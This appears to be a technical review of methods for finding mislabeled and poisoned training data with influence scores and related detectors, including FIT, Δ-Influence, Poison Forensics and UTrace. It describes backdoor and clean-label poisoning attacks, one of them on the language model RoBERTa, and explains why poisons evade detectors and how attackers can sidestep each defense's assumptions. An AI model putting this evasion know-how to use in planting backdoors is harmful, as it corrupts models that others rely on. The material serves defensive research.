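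### Benchmarks with realistic errors

George and colleagues treat all these detectors, together with TracIn and self-influence, as ways of probing a trained model. Each detector measures some quantity on every example, perhaps at several points in training, and combines the measurements into one score. For example, the area under the margin combines margins, and TracIn combines gradients.

One benchmark used 19 text and tabular datasets labeled by imperfect hand-written rules. For example, a rule might label every message that contains a certain word as spam. In one test, researchers corrected the 10% of labels that each detector rated most likely to be wrong, then retrained the model. On most datasets, this helped more than correcting a random 10%. However, the detectors' results overlapped heavily and the best detector varied between datasets, so no method, including TracIn and self-influence,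 was clearly the best overall.

AGRA was the most consistent method. It compares the direction of an example's gradient with that of the average gradient of a batch of other examples. A wrong label tends to push the parameters in a different direction from the rest of the data. Unlike self-influence, this comparison ignores the length of the gradient.

George and colleagues also ran the tests with 30% of the labels assigned at random. Results on these random errors did not clearly correlate with results on rule-based errors, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that flip labels at random, such as Koh and Liang's spam test.

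Pickler and colleagues included human mistakes from CIFAR-10N and two collections of web photos, Clothing1M and Food-101N. They assumed a reviewer checks as many examples as there are wrong labels and corrects every error among them. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels the reviewer would miss. The confident-learning row uses held-out predictions and the variant that flags the examples with the lowest p in each class.

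| Detector | CIFAR-10N, majority | CIFAR-10N, worst | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High loss, final epoch | 33.9 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Area under the margin | 23.9 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Dataset cartography | 25.2 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Mean probability with logit margin | 23.4 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Confident learning | 37.4 | 16.5 | 38.4 | 44.7 |

The most reliable detector across all 17 test settings was a new combination that averages the class probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin from those averages. The margin matters most when annotators confuse particular pairs of classes. In an artificial test of this kind on CIFAR-100, dataset cartography missed 41% of the wrong labels and the new combination missed 18%. About 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10N's "worst" label set are wrong, and a reviewer who checked the 40% of images that the best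 detector ranked as most suspicious would still leave about 5% of the dataset mislabeled.

Held-out predictions generally did not improve detection enough to justify the extra training. Pickler and colleagues suggest that each model may be weaker because it trains on less data, and that probabilities from different models may not be directly comparable. They also chose the number of epochs by validation accuracy, which usually stopped training before the network had memorized many errors. Held-out predictions are more useful when training has gone on too long. The benchmark covers only methods that use model outputs, so it doesn't test whether gradients would improve detection.

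### Influence scores on the same images

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, compare gradient-based and output-based detectors. They trained a small vision transformer for 40 epochs, until it predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels in its training data, then scored 5,000 training images. The table gives AUROC values for human label errors.

| Detector | CIFAR-10N, majority | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
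|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, final model | 0.880 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| Self-influence, final model | 0.881 | 0.747 | 0.797 |
| Label-swap audit, final model | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.912 |
| TracIn, five checkpoints | 0.987 | 0.934 | 0.920 |
| Loss after two epochs | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.932 |
| Confident learning | 0.989 | 0.967 | 0.925 |

Self-influence on the final model, computed here as TracIn with a single checkpoint, performs almost exactly like the loss, as expected from its dependence on the prediction error. TracIn with five checkpoints does much better, but so does the plain loss after two epochs. Li and colleagues report both for eight combinations of network and labels, including artificial errors. The early loss scored higher than TracIn in seven and 0.001 lower in the eighth. Most of TracIn's success on these images therefore probably comes from using the model before it had memorized the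 errors, not from the gradients.

TracIn did much worse on CIFAR-10N in Ye and colleagues' test than in Li and colleagues'. Ye and colleagues used it to look for training examples that harm performance on a validation set, while Li and colleagues summed each example's self-influence over checkpoints, starting with one from the second epoch. The gap may be largely because Li and colleagues used that early checkpoint and because self-influence avoids having effects on different validation examples cancel out.

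Li and colleagues' label-swap audit takes the absolute value of every entry in an example's gradient and divides each by their sum. The result shows which parameters the example would change most, regardless of the gradient's overall size. Memorizing a label shrinks the gradient but largely preserves this pattern. The audit then finds the other class whose average pattern is most similar and recomputes the gradient as if the example had that label. If the new label fits better than the recorded one, the audit flags the example and proposes the new label. For example, a cat image labeled "dog" still activates the network like a cat, so with the label "cat" its pattern matches those of other cat images.

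Gradient length does seem to hide memorized errors. Without the division by the total, the audit's AUROC on the "worst" labels falls from 0.965 to 0.784, close to that of the loss. The full audit flagged 72% of those wrong labels with 97% precision. Confident learning's reported figures imply about 81% recall with 93% precision.

TracIn had a clearer advantage on text. Li and colleagues trained three language models on news articles with human topic labels, 38% of which were wrong. TracIn's AUROC was about 0.84 for all three models, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for the label-swap audit and 0.46 to 0.65 for the final loss. The comparison omits confident learning and the early loss, so TracIn's advantage may again come from using earlier checkpoints.

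The methods differ more in the computation they need than in their detection results. Recording losses or margins during training adds almost no computation, while TracIn needs saved checkpoints and gradients at each one. Confident learning took four more training runs, about 23 minutes on one GPU, to score all 50,000 training images. The label-swap audit scored the same images in 146 seconds, about ten times faster, and took 14 seconds for a subset of 5,000.

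### Mistakes that annotators share

On CIFAR-10N, good detectors found most of the wrong labels. They did much worse on RVL-CDIP, a standard dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Each page is assigned to one of 16 categories, such as letter, memo or invoice, which the original release did not define. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes how seven volunteers checked every page over about two years, using written criteria. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Roughly half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the categories, and most of the rest belonged in a different one. The errors were also systematic, since 84% of the "letters" that belonged in another category were memos.

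Larson and Leach then tested confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven models trained on the separate training pages. The review had found that 11.8% of the test labels were wrong or doubtful. With default settings, confident learning found 10.5% to 22.8% of these bad labels, depending on the model, and 40% to 57% of the pages it flagged had bad labels. It estimated that only 2% to 6% of the labels were wrong. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found 24% to 38% of the bad labels, with slightly lower precision.

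The most accurate model, LayoutLMv3, found the fewest errors. This is plausible because accuracy against the original labels partly measures how well a model has learned the annotators' mistakes. If many training memos are labeled "letter", a good model can learn to confidently predict "letter" for similar test pages. Held-out predictions do not help when the training pages contain the same mistakes. About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which could make the problem worse if both copies have the same wrong label.

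Self-influence would probably miss many of the same pages, since it is small wherever the model confidently predicts the recorded label. Li and colleagues moved 40% of CIFAR-100 labels to a similar class, always the same one for each original class. On these artificial errors, the AUROC was 0.59 for the final loss, 0.69 for confident learning, 0.71 for TracIn and 0.94 for the label-swap audit. The audit might therefore find more of the errors in RVL-CDIP too, but this evidence is indirect. The artificial errors affected random images within each class, while the mislabeled memos may share features that set them apart from other memos.

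### Rare but correct examples

These detectors also flag examples that are correct but unusual. A training set with only one photograph of a hairless cat gives the model little basis for predicting "cat" for it. The photograph's loss therefore stays high for longer, its average margin is low and its self-influence is high. Confident learning may do even worse, because it scores the photograph with a model trained on no hairless cats. George and colleagues point out that where examples are few, the data alone may not be enough to tell such an exception from an error.

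Li and colleagues treat the original CIFAR-100 labels as correct, so any image flagged there counts as a false alarm. The label-swap audit flagged 9% of the images after two epochs of training and 1% after 40, while confident learning flagged 4.6%. After two epochs the network still misclassified about 9% of the images, and the audit flagged 65% of those but under 4% of the rest. Scores from early in training therefore also flag images that the network has yet to learn.

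Human labeling mistakes are harder to distinguish from difficult examples because people tend to mislabel difficult images. Li and colleagues studied CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels per image, and used one randomly chosen label for each image. About 5% of these labels were wrong. Of the wrong labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. These figures imply that about one in four of these difficult images had a wrong label, so a detector that flagged exactly these images would be wrong about three times out of four.

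Most detectors in George and colleagues' benchmark removed a larger share of the smaller classes than of the larger ones. Filtering each class separately prevents a class from disappearing, but it made no consistent difference to the final model. Another approach is to train the model on altered copies of each image, such as crops or reflections. These copies can help it learn a rare but clear example, but they don't make an ambiguous one clearer.

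### Dropping, relabeling and reweighting

The simplest response is to drop the flagged examples and retrain. Li and colleagues did this for three of the detectors and measured percent accuracy on the test set. For the loss detector, they removed as many images as the label-swap audit had flagged.

| Training labels | Nothing removed | Highest final loss | Label-swap audit | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
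| CIFAR-10N, majority | 94.6 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 72.1 | 81.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100N | 68.9 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 78.9 |
| Food-101N | 80.3 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.3 |

Removing random images instead changed accuracy by less than two points. The most precise detector did not give the best model. On CIFAR-100N, 16% of the images that confident learning removed had correct labels, compared with 4.5% for the audit, but confident learning removed more images and more of the errors. Removing some correctly labeled images does little harm when many similar ones remain. Average test accuracy is a weaker measure of the effect on rare images, because few of them are in the test set.

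Dropping examples also requires choosing how many to drop. George and colleagues found that filtering usually helped when they chose the cutoff with a clean validation set. When the validation set contained the same kinds of errors as the training set, the best cutoff was often to remove nothing, and filtering gave no improvement. A model scores higher on such a validation set if it reproduces the wrong labels.

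Relabeling keeps the example but requires the right label. For wrong labels in CIFAR-10N, the label-swap audit's suggestion was correct 77% to 93% of the time, depending on the network and the set of labels. For CIFAR-100N it was correct only 39% to 65% of the time, so accepting every suggestion would replace many wrong labels with other wrong labels. On RVL-CDIP, even the human reviewers could assign a new category to only about a quarter of the bad test pages.

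Larson and Leach therefore combined the two, relabeling pages where they could and dropping the others. They tested the retrained models on about 1,000 documents from other sources, which do not share the original labeling mistakes. Accuracy averaged over the categories rose for every model, by 1.6 to 9.6 points, with LayoutLMv3 rising from 90.0% to 97.2%.

Other methods avoid an all-or-nothing decision. Semi-supervised learning discards a suspicious label but still uses the image. Reweighting makes a doubtful example count for less, so a rare but correct one still has some effect. Some algorithms learn these weights from a small trusted dataset, although errors in that dataset can do a lot of damage. George and colleagues argue that clean data may be better used to learn weights, or simply for training, than to choose a cutoff.

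## Tracing one wrong prediction back to the poisons behind it

Most of the detectors described so far look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. Deliberate poisons can escape them, because a clean-label poison has a plausible label and models often learn a backdoor early in training. But if an attack succeeds, the developer can start from the wrong prediction it caused and compute every training example's influence on that prediction. The poisons should have the highest positive scores.

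### Why well-learned poisons score low

In practice the poisons often rank low, and Hammoudeh and Lowd show why in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labeled "airplane". Networks trained on the photographs alone called new zeros frogs about as often as airplanes. Networks trained with the 150 zeros always answered "airplane", so the zeros caused that answer. But none of TracIn, the influence function or representer points consistently put training zeros among the five most influential examples for a test zero, and the influence function put frogs at the top.

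The zeros were very easy to learn, like the clothing that Myrtakis and colleagues inserted among digits. The zeros' typical loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. An example with a tiny loss usually has a tiny gradient, which makes the product of that gradient and the test gradient tiny too. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. It also makes memorized label errors hard to find with self-influence, but poisons are especially prone to it because each one helps the model learn the others. As with label errors, TracIn had an advantage over methods that use only the final model because it uses early checkpoints.

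Their correction, renormalization, divides each gradient by its length. Suppose we are comparing two training examples against a test example whose gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Training example | Gradient | Length | Product with test gradient | Product divided by both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | (0.04, 0.03) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Clean | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0.18 |

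The plain product ranks the clean example far above the poison. The division reverses the order because the poison's gradient points in almost the same direction as the test gradient, and the clean example's does not.

Applied to TracIn, the correction gives a score called GAS (gradient aggregated similarity):

GAS(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ [∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, z′)] / [‖∇L(wᵢ, z)‖ ‖∇L(wᵢ, z′)‖]

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Dividing by the length of the test gradient doesn't change the ranking at a single checkpoint, but it stops a checkpoint with a very long test gradient from dominating the sum. GAS no longer estimates how much the loss changes, so it is useful for ranking examples but not for predicting the effect of removing them.

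In the test with zeros, every renormalized method consistently put zeros in all top five places. A variant, GAS-L, normalizes each layer separately. In one of the networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the test gradient's length, so they could outweigh evidence from the other layers.

### Finding the target among many inputs

Hammoudeh and Lowd propose a method called FIT for defenders who suspect an attack but don't know which input it targets. An attacker who can add only a few examples needs each one to have a strong effect on the target. The target should therefore have unusually many very influential training examples, while an ordinary input has many weak influences and few strong ones.

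FIT computes the GAS scores of all training examples on each test input, using the label that the model predicted. For an ordinary input, the scores roughly follow a bell curve. For a target, the poisons form a separate clump far to the right, which makes the upper tail unusually heavy. To measure this, FIT subtracts the median from each score and divides by a robust measure of spread. It uses these instead of the mean and standard deviation, which the poisons would distort. The measure of spread is about 2.22 times the lower quartile of the differences between all pairs of scores, which equals the standard deviation on a bell curve but hardly changes when a few scores are extreme.

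FIT measures the heaviness of the tail by the κ-th largest of these standardized scores. With 1,000 training examples and κ = 10, an ordinary input would get a value of about 2.3. If 20 poisons all had scores eight spreads above the median, their target would get at least 8. FIT ranks the test inputs by this value, so it can easily miss an attack that uses fewer than κ poisons. It may also fail when poisons make up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because they are too common to count as outliers.

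Once FIT has picked a likely target, it removes the training examples with the highest standardized scores, retrains the model and repeats this until the model no longer gives the attacker's answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on four published attacks:

- a speech backdoor, where a short burst of noise at the start of a recording makes the model hear the next digit up
- an image backdoor, where the trigger is one bright pixel, four bright pixels or faint noise over the whole picture
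- a text poisoning attack on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, which the attack makes misjudge the sentiment of a chosen phrase
- a clean-label attack that surrounds one target photograph, in the network's internal representation, with slightly altered images of another class

FIT identified the targets of the first three attacks almost perfectly. The clean-label attack had a single target in each trial, so average precision was 1 divided by the target's rank. The mean was above 0.8, so the target must have ranked first in more than 60% of the trials. The table shows the results of the removal step when it used GAS and started from a randomly chosen true target.

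| Attack | Poisons in training data | Poisons removed | Clean data removed | Attack success before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% |
| Image backdoor | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% |
| Text poison | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% |
| Clean-label image poison | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% |

The procedure continues until the attack fails on the chosen target, so a better test for the backdoors is whether they still work on other inputs with the trigger. The backdoors' success rate on these inputs fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images. Accuracy on clean test data changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of the four cases.

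### Changing the test example

Another approach starts from one known failure and checks how the influence scores respond when that example changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, build it on EK-FAC, a version of the influence function that approximates the Hessian layer by layer. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the influence of every training example on the affected test image, paired with the wrong label that the model gave it.
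2. Alter the image with a standard transformation, such as a rotation, a blur or a change of color, and pair it with a random label.
3. Compute all the influence scores again and subtract the original ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other transformations and labels.
5. Flag the training examples whose influence falls by more than a threshold in nearly all of the repetitions.

In this method, the drop in the poisons' scores is called influence collapse. The last-layer formula for TracIn shows why changing the label should cause it. Suppose an attacker wants images with a trigger to be classified as "fish". The model gives a dog photograph with the trigger probabilities of 0.90 for fish, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for cat. For a poisoned training image labeled "fish", the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The dot product of the two prediction errors is 0.033 when the test label is "fish"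 and −0.217 when it is "cat", because training on the poison makes "fish" more probable and "cat" less probable.

The formula multiplies this product by the similarity of the two images' features. If the similarity is 10 for the poison, which shares the trigger, its influence falls from 0.33 to −2.17. The influence of a clean fish photograph with the same probabilities but a similarity of 1 falls only from 0.033 to −0.217. The influence of clean examples of the attacker's class can therefore drop, and a method that only changed the label would flag many of them. Altering the image makes these drops less consistent, so fewer clean examples pass the test in step 5.

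Testing each change separately supports this. In one attack on CIFAR-10, changing only the label found all the poisons with 6.3% precision, while changing only the image found 26.4% of them with 28.9% precision. Changing both found all of them with 13.3% precision.

The main experiments covered three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: BadNets, a frequency trigger and Witches' Brew. The frequency trigger changes labels as BadNets does, but its pattern is almost invisible and spreads over the whole image. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack that slightly changes training images so that their gradients match the gradient that would produce the wrong answer on one chosen test image.

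Li, Li and colleagues compared Δ-Influence with five other detectors. Two use the network's internal features. Spectral signatures flags images that stand out along the main direction of variation in their class, and activation clustering splits each class into groups and removes the smallest. A third flags images with unusual frequency patterns. The last two, TRAK and plain EK-FAC, rank training examples by their influence on the affected image. The table gives precision and recall, in percent, on CIFAR-10, where 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisons.

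| Detector | Frequency trigger | Witches' Brew | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1.3 / 88.3 | 1.4 / 96.8 | 3.6 / 88.3 |
| Activation clustering | 2.2 / 99.1 | 2.1 / 93.4 | 2.2 / 94.9 |
| Frequency detector | 0.4 / 3.2 | 10.2 / 93.6 | 8.0 / 72.3 |
| TRAK | 1.4 / 70.6 | 1.0 / 49.8 | 1.9 / 93.6 |
| EK-FAC | 2.9 / 100 | 0.8 / 17.4 | 2.8 / 67.1 |
| Δ-Influence | 13.3 / 100 | 3.3 / 19.4 | 17.6 / 99.1 |

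Random flagging would have a precision of about 1%. Δ-Influence does much better on the frequency trigger, but it flags roughly 3,300 clean images along with the 500 poisons. That many false positives may be acceptable for retraining a model, but not for accusing whoever supplied the flagged images.

When the model was retrained from scratch without the images Δ-Influence flagged, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six combinations of attack and dataset. Activation clustering and plain EK-FAC, the next best detectors, achieved this in three. Li, Li and colleagues chose each detector's settings on a validation set by how well it found poisons, which a defender with one bad prediction could not do. The tests therefore don't show how well Δ-Influence would work without tuning, though the researchers report that a threshold of zero usually works well.

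Δ-Influence found only about a fifth of the Witches' Brew poisons, yet removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. Removing the other four fifths of the poisons instead left the attack 100% successful. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that only a few poisons matter and that Δ-Influence finds those. This is plausible, but the two removals were not quite comparable. The second removed only poisons, whereas the first also removed about 2,800 clean images, because only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisons. Removing those clean images may have helped to change the prediction on a single test image.

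On a third dataset, Imagenette, which has larger photographs from ten classes, Δ-Influence again stopped all three attacks. Plain EK-FAC did too, but it removed more clean images, which lowered accuracy. Using several affected test images instead of one also helped. For BadNets on Imagenette, the precision of Δ-Influence rose from 49% with one image to 67% with five, with no loss of recall, but ten images gave almost no further improvement.

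Starting from a known training poison was less reliable than starting from a failed prediction. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, it reduced recall from 19.4% to 8.4%, and the attack still worked after retraining.

### Discarding innocent data in groups

The methods above all score training examples individually. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues argue in *Poison Forensics* (2022) that this is poorly suited to poisoning, which usually needs many examples acting together. When they used the influence function to trace a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

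Their method looks for groups of training examples that the attack works without. If a group is clean, a model trained without it should still make the same mistake, perhaps with more confidence because poisons are now a larger share of the data. The method discards such groups until it can discard no more, then treats the remaining examples as the poisons.

To form the groups, the method calculates how the last layer would change if the model forgot each training example. It replaces the example's label with equal probabilities for all classes, as if the model had learned nothing from it, and computes the gradient. K-means clustering then splits the examples into two groups based on how similar their gradients are.

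The method next tests whether the mistake depends on either group. Retraining without each group would be slow, so it fine-tunes a copy of the model to assign equal probability to every class for the group's examples while still fitting all the other training data. If the loss on the misclassified input, computed with the wrong label, does not rise, the method discards the group. It then splits the remaining examples and repeats the test.

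For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the original model's average loss on the attacker's answer was 0.09. Removing an innocent group of training examples lowered it to 0.02, while removing the poisons raised it to 6.91. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 91%, 98% and 0.1% for the attacker's answer, so the test clearly distinguished the poisons from the innocent group. Tracing this attack took about three rounds of splitting, while a clean-label attack on the same dataset took about eleven because its poisons resemble clean images more closely.

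Shan and colleagues tested six attacks, using 1,000 mistakes for each combination of attack and dataset. The table shows some of the results, with running times on one GPU.

| Attack and data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan backdoor, 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Eyeglasses as trigger, 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
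| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor, 600,000 files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

Poison Forensics had a precision of at least 98.4% and a recall of at least 96.8% across all the tests. Spectral signatures came close on BadNets and the Trojan backdoor, but its precision was only 43% on the eyeglasses trigger and 2% on the malware. Poison Forensics also had far higher precision on Witches' Brew than Δ-Influence, but the two studies used different networks and attack settings. In the image backdoor tests of Poison Forensics, poisons made up 10% of the training data, compared with about 1% or less in the CIFAR tests of Δ-Influence.

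The poisons the method missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. When Shan and colleagues repeated the eyeglasses attack without the images the trace had missed, its success rate fell by only 0.08%. When they left out the same number of randomly chosen poisons, the success rate fell by 1.02%.

### From examples to contributors

A company that buys or pools data may mainly want to know who supplied the poisons. If it keeps good records, it can look up the source of each flagged example. This is harder when contributors keep their data secret. Hospitals, for example, can train a shared model with secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptography to let several servers compute on data that none of them can see. Publishing a score for each patient record could reveal private information, so a trace should give only one score per contributor.

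An earlier method, Camel, makes the model forget one contributor's data at a time and checks whether the mistake disappears. This can fail when two contributors supply the same poisons, just as leave-one-out influence can fail when the training set contains duplicate photographs.

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) uses GAS instead, because GAS gives a poison the same score at a given checkpoint however many copies there are. Averaging GAS over all of a contributor's data would hide a small number of poisons. If 32 of 5,000 images had a score of 0.8 and the rest averaged zero, the contributor's average would be about 0.005. UTrace therefore averages only the k highest scores, which in this example gives 0.8 for k = 32. If k is too small, the selection may miss the poisons, and if k is too large, clean examples dilute their scores.

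Most tests had ten contributors, one to four of them malicious. Rose and colleagues set a threshold intended to accuse only 0.1% of contributors when the mistake was an ordinary one. The table gives the percentage of malicious contributors that UTrace and an unlearning method like Camel identified on CIFAR-10. The subpopulation attack mislabels examples to cause errors on one subgroup of inputs, and Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor.

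| Attack | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Unlearning, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8 | 95.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Subpopulation | 72.2 | 24.0 | 92.1 | 1.6 |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3 | 0.2 | 79.4 | 9.4 |

UTrace worked better than unlearning when the subpopulation attack came from several contributors. It also wrongly flagged fewer honest contributors on BadNets. With one malicious contributor, UTrace flagged 0.02% of the honest ones, compared with about 2.5% for unlearning. Both methods were weak on the clean-label attacks, though unlearning did better than UTrace on Sleeper Agent. UTrace's ranking was still informative where the threshold failed. For Witches' Brew, a malicious contributor always had the highest UTrace score, even in the tests with four malicious contributors, where none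 of them passed the threshold.

Contributors may have deleted their data by the time someone notices a failure. UTrace therefore computes gradients for the last layers at several checkpoints during training, compresses them and stores them encrypted. For CIFAR-10, a trace takes between 44 seconds and about 4 minutes over a local network, depending on the protocol.

Federated learning poses a related problem, because each participant trains on its own data and shares only model updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLForensics, the first tracing method for that setting. It is meant for cases where defenses during training have failed and the poisoned model is already in use.

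### When no poison caused the mistake

All of these methods start from a suspicious prediction, but that prediction may be an ordinary mistake. It may also come from an evasion attack, in which an attacker alters a test input to fool a model trained on clean data. In both cases there are no poisons to find, so a method that always flags some training examples will flag clean ones.

FIT has this weakness because it compares inputs only with one another, so some input always ranks first. Ordinary predictions also have influential training examples. In a test without an attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the highest-ranked training examples for particular test images, and the model misclassified those images more often than after random removals. If FIT picked an ordinary mistake as its target, it could keep deleting useful data until the prediction changed. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting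 how much it may remove before a person investigates.

Δ-Influence relies on the developer to decide whether an input is malicious. The label calculation above suggests that the method could flag clean examples when the model makes an ordinary mistake, since examples that support the predicted class lose influence when the label changes. It also can't explain an evasion attack, which involves no poisoned training data.

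Poison Forensics also checks whether poisoning caused the wrong prediction at all. An ordinary mistake or an evasion attack usually depends on details of the model that would change if it forgot any large part of its training data. So if the method can't discard either of the first two groups, it rules out poisoning and stops. Shan and colleagues tested this on 100 ordinary mistakes from each of five datasets and 100 inputs from each of four evasion attacks on each dataset. The method attributed none of them to poisoning.

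UTrace relies on its threshold instead. Rose and colleagues set it by training models on clean data and recording the contributors' scores for ordinary mistakes. A defender would need similar clean data to do the same, and the false accusation rate could be higher if that data differed much from what the contributors supplied. UTrace also assumes that whoever reports the mistake is honest, and both studies warn that someone could craft a misclassified input to frame an innocent contributor.

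## Backdoored images when no failure has been observed

Tracing starts from a wrong prediction, but a backdoor may not cause one until the attacker uses the trigger. A developer who checks the dataset before then can still compute self-influence, but it tends to rank backdoored images low.

### Why backdoored images look easy

Suppose an attacker puts the same patch on 50 photographs and labels them all "fish". A model can fit all 50 labels by learning one rule, that the patch means "fish". A random label error follows no such rule, so the model has to memorize it separately.

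In the least-squares model used earlier for label errors, suppose 50 training examples share a trigger, and their recorded values are on average 10 higher than their other inputs would predict. The model gives the trigger a weight of about 10, matching that average. An example whose recorded value is 11 higher then has a residual of only 1. Because 50 examples share the trigger, it adds only 1/50 = 0.02 to the example's leverage. If the ordinary inputs add another 0.01, the example's self-influence is 1² × 0.03 = 0.03, compared with 0.98 for the isolated wrong value in the earlier example.

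Deleting this example changes the trigger's weight only from 10 to 9.98, because the other 49 examples still support it. Deleting all 50 reduces the weight to zero, which lowers the prediction for an input with the trigger by 10. As with duplicate photographs, scores for single examples are a poor guide to the effect of the group.

Neural networks also tend to learn backdoors early. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In every case, the average training loss fell much faster on backdoored images than on clean ones. The loss on backdoored images fell faster for stronger attacks, and for six of the nine it was almost zero after two epochs. Adding up self-influence over early checkpoints helps to find label errors, but it is less useful for finding backdoored images because the model has usually fitted them by then.

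Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, directly measured how much backdoored images support one another. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave them all the same label and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more altered images a model had trained on, the larger its margin on other altered images, while its margin on clean images stayed the same.

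### Backdoors and natural features

Clean images can also support one another. Photographs of cats do, for example, because they share ears and whiskers. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

In the first of their three examples, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these photographs were more likely to predict "cat" when a test image contained a hat. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag it.

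The other two examples involve no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a test image can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". An attacker could exploit either effect.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to triggers found in models that nobody had attacked. Sets that included images with these triggers did not separate into groups any more clearly than sets of clean images.

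These examples show that a detector has to rely on some assumption, though they are not a formal proof of impossibility. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that each common assumption also gives attackers a way around the defense. Some defenses assume that poisons stand apart in the network's internal features, which an attacker can try to prevent. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a large one, such as a hat. A third group assumes that training on the poisons does not improve accuracy on clean images, but clean-label poisons can improve it.

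### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when exactly k other images with it are in the training set. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

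Suppose the average margin on images with a trigger is −4 when the training set contains no poisoned images and +6 when it contains 500. Each poisoned image then adds 0.02 on average. If 500 images with grass in the background raise the average margin on other images with grass from 3 to 3.5, each adds only 0.001.

The assumption follows partly from what an attacker wants. A successful backdoor must raise the margin from low to high, so its strength must be large for some k. If a natural feature with as many supporting images were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and there would be little reason to flag the trigger instead.

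Nobody knows in advance which feature to measure, so Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, a technique developed by Ilyas and colleagues. A datamodel predicts a model's output on one example from the list of examples in its training set:

margin on z ≈ Σⱼ w(z, j) · [1 if j is in the training set, 0 if not]

To find the weights, a researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's margin on z and fits a linear regression. The weight w(z, j) is an influence score, the average effect on z's margin of including example j in the training data. Repeating the regression with each training example as z gives a table with one row and one column per example.

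The strength of any feature is approximately the average weight in this table between images that have the feature, minus the average weight those images receive from all other images. Suppose the weights between 500 poisons average 0.02 and all other weights are close to zero. The group of all 500 poisons then has a strength of about 0.02. A group of 250 poisons and 250 clean images has a strength of only about 0.005, because only a quarter of its pairs consist of two poisons.

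Finding the poisons therefore means finding the group with the highest strength. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the set of poisons if the datamodels are accurate enough, the trigger is the strongest feature by a sufficient margin, and the number of poisons is known. In practice the number of poisons is unknown, and an exact search is too slow. Even a simplified search took several days with commercial optimization software.

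They use an approximate search instead. It starts from a random group of a fixed size and repeatedly swaps a member for a non-member, choosing the swap that raises the score most, until no swap raises it. They ran the search from 1,000 starting points for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images. An image's final score depends on how often it appears in the resulting groups, with smaller groups counting for more.

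### Detection, retraining and cost

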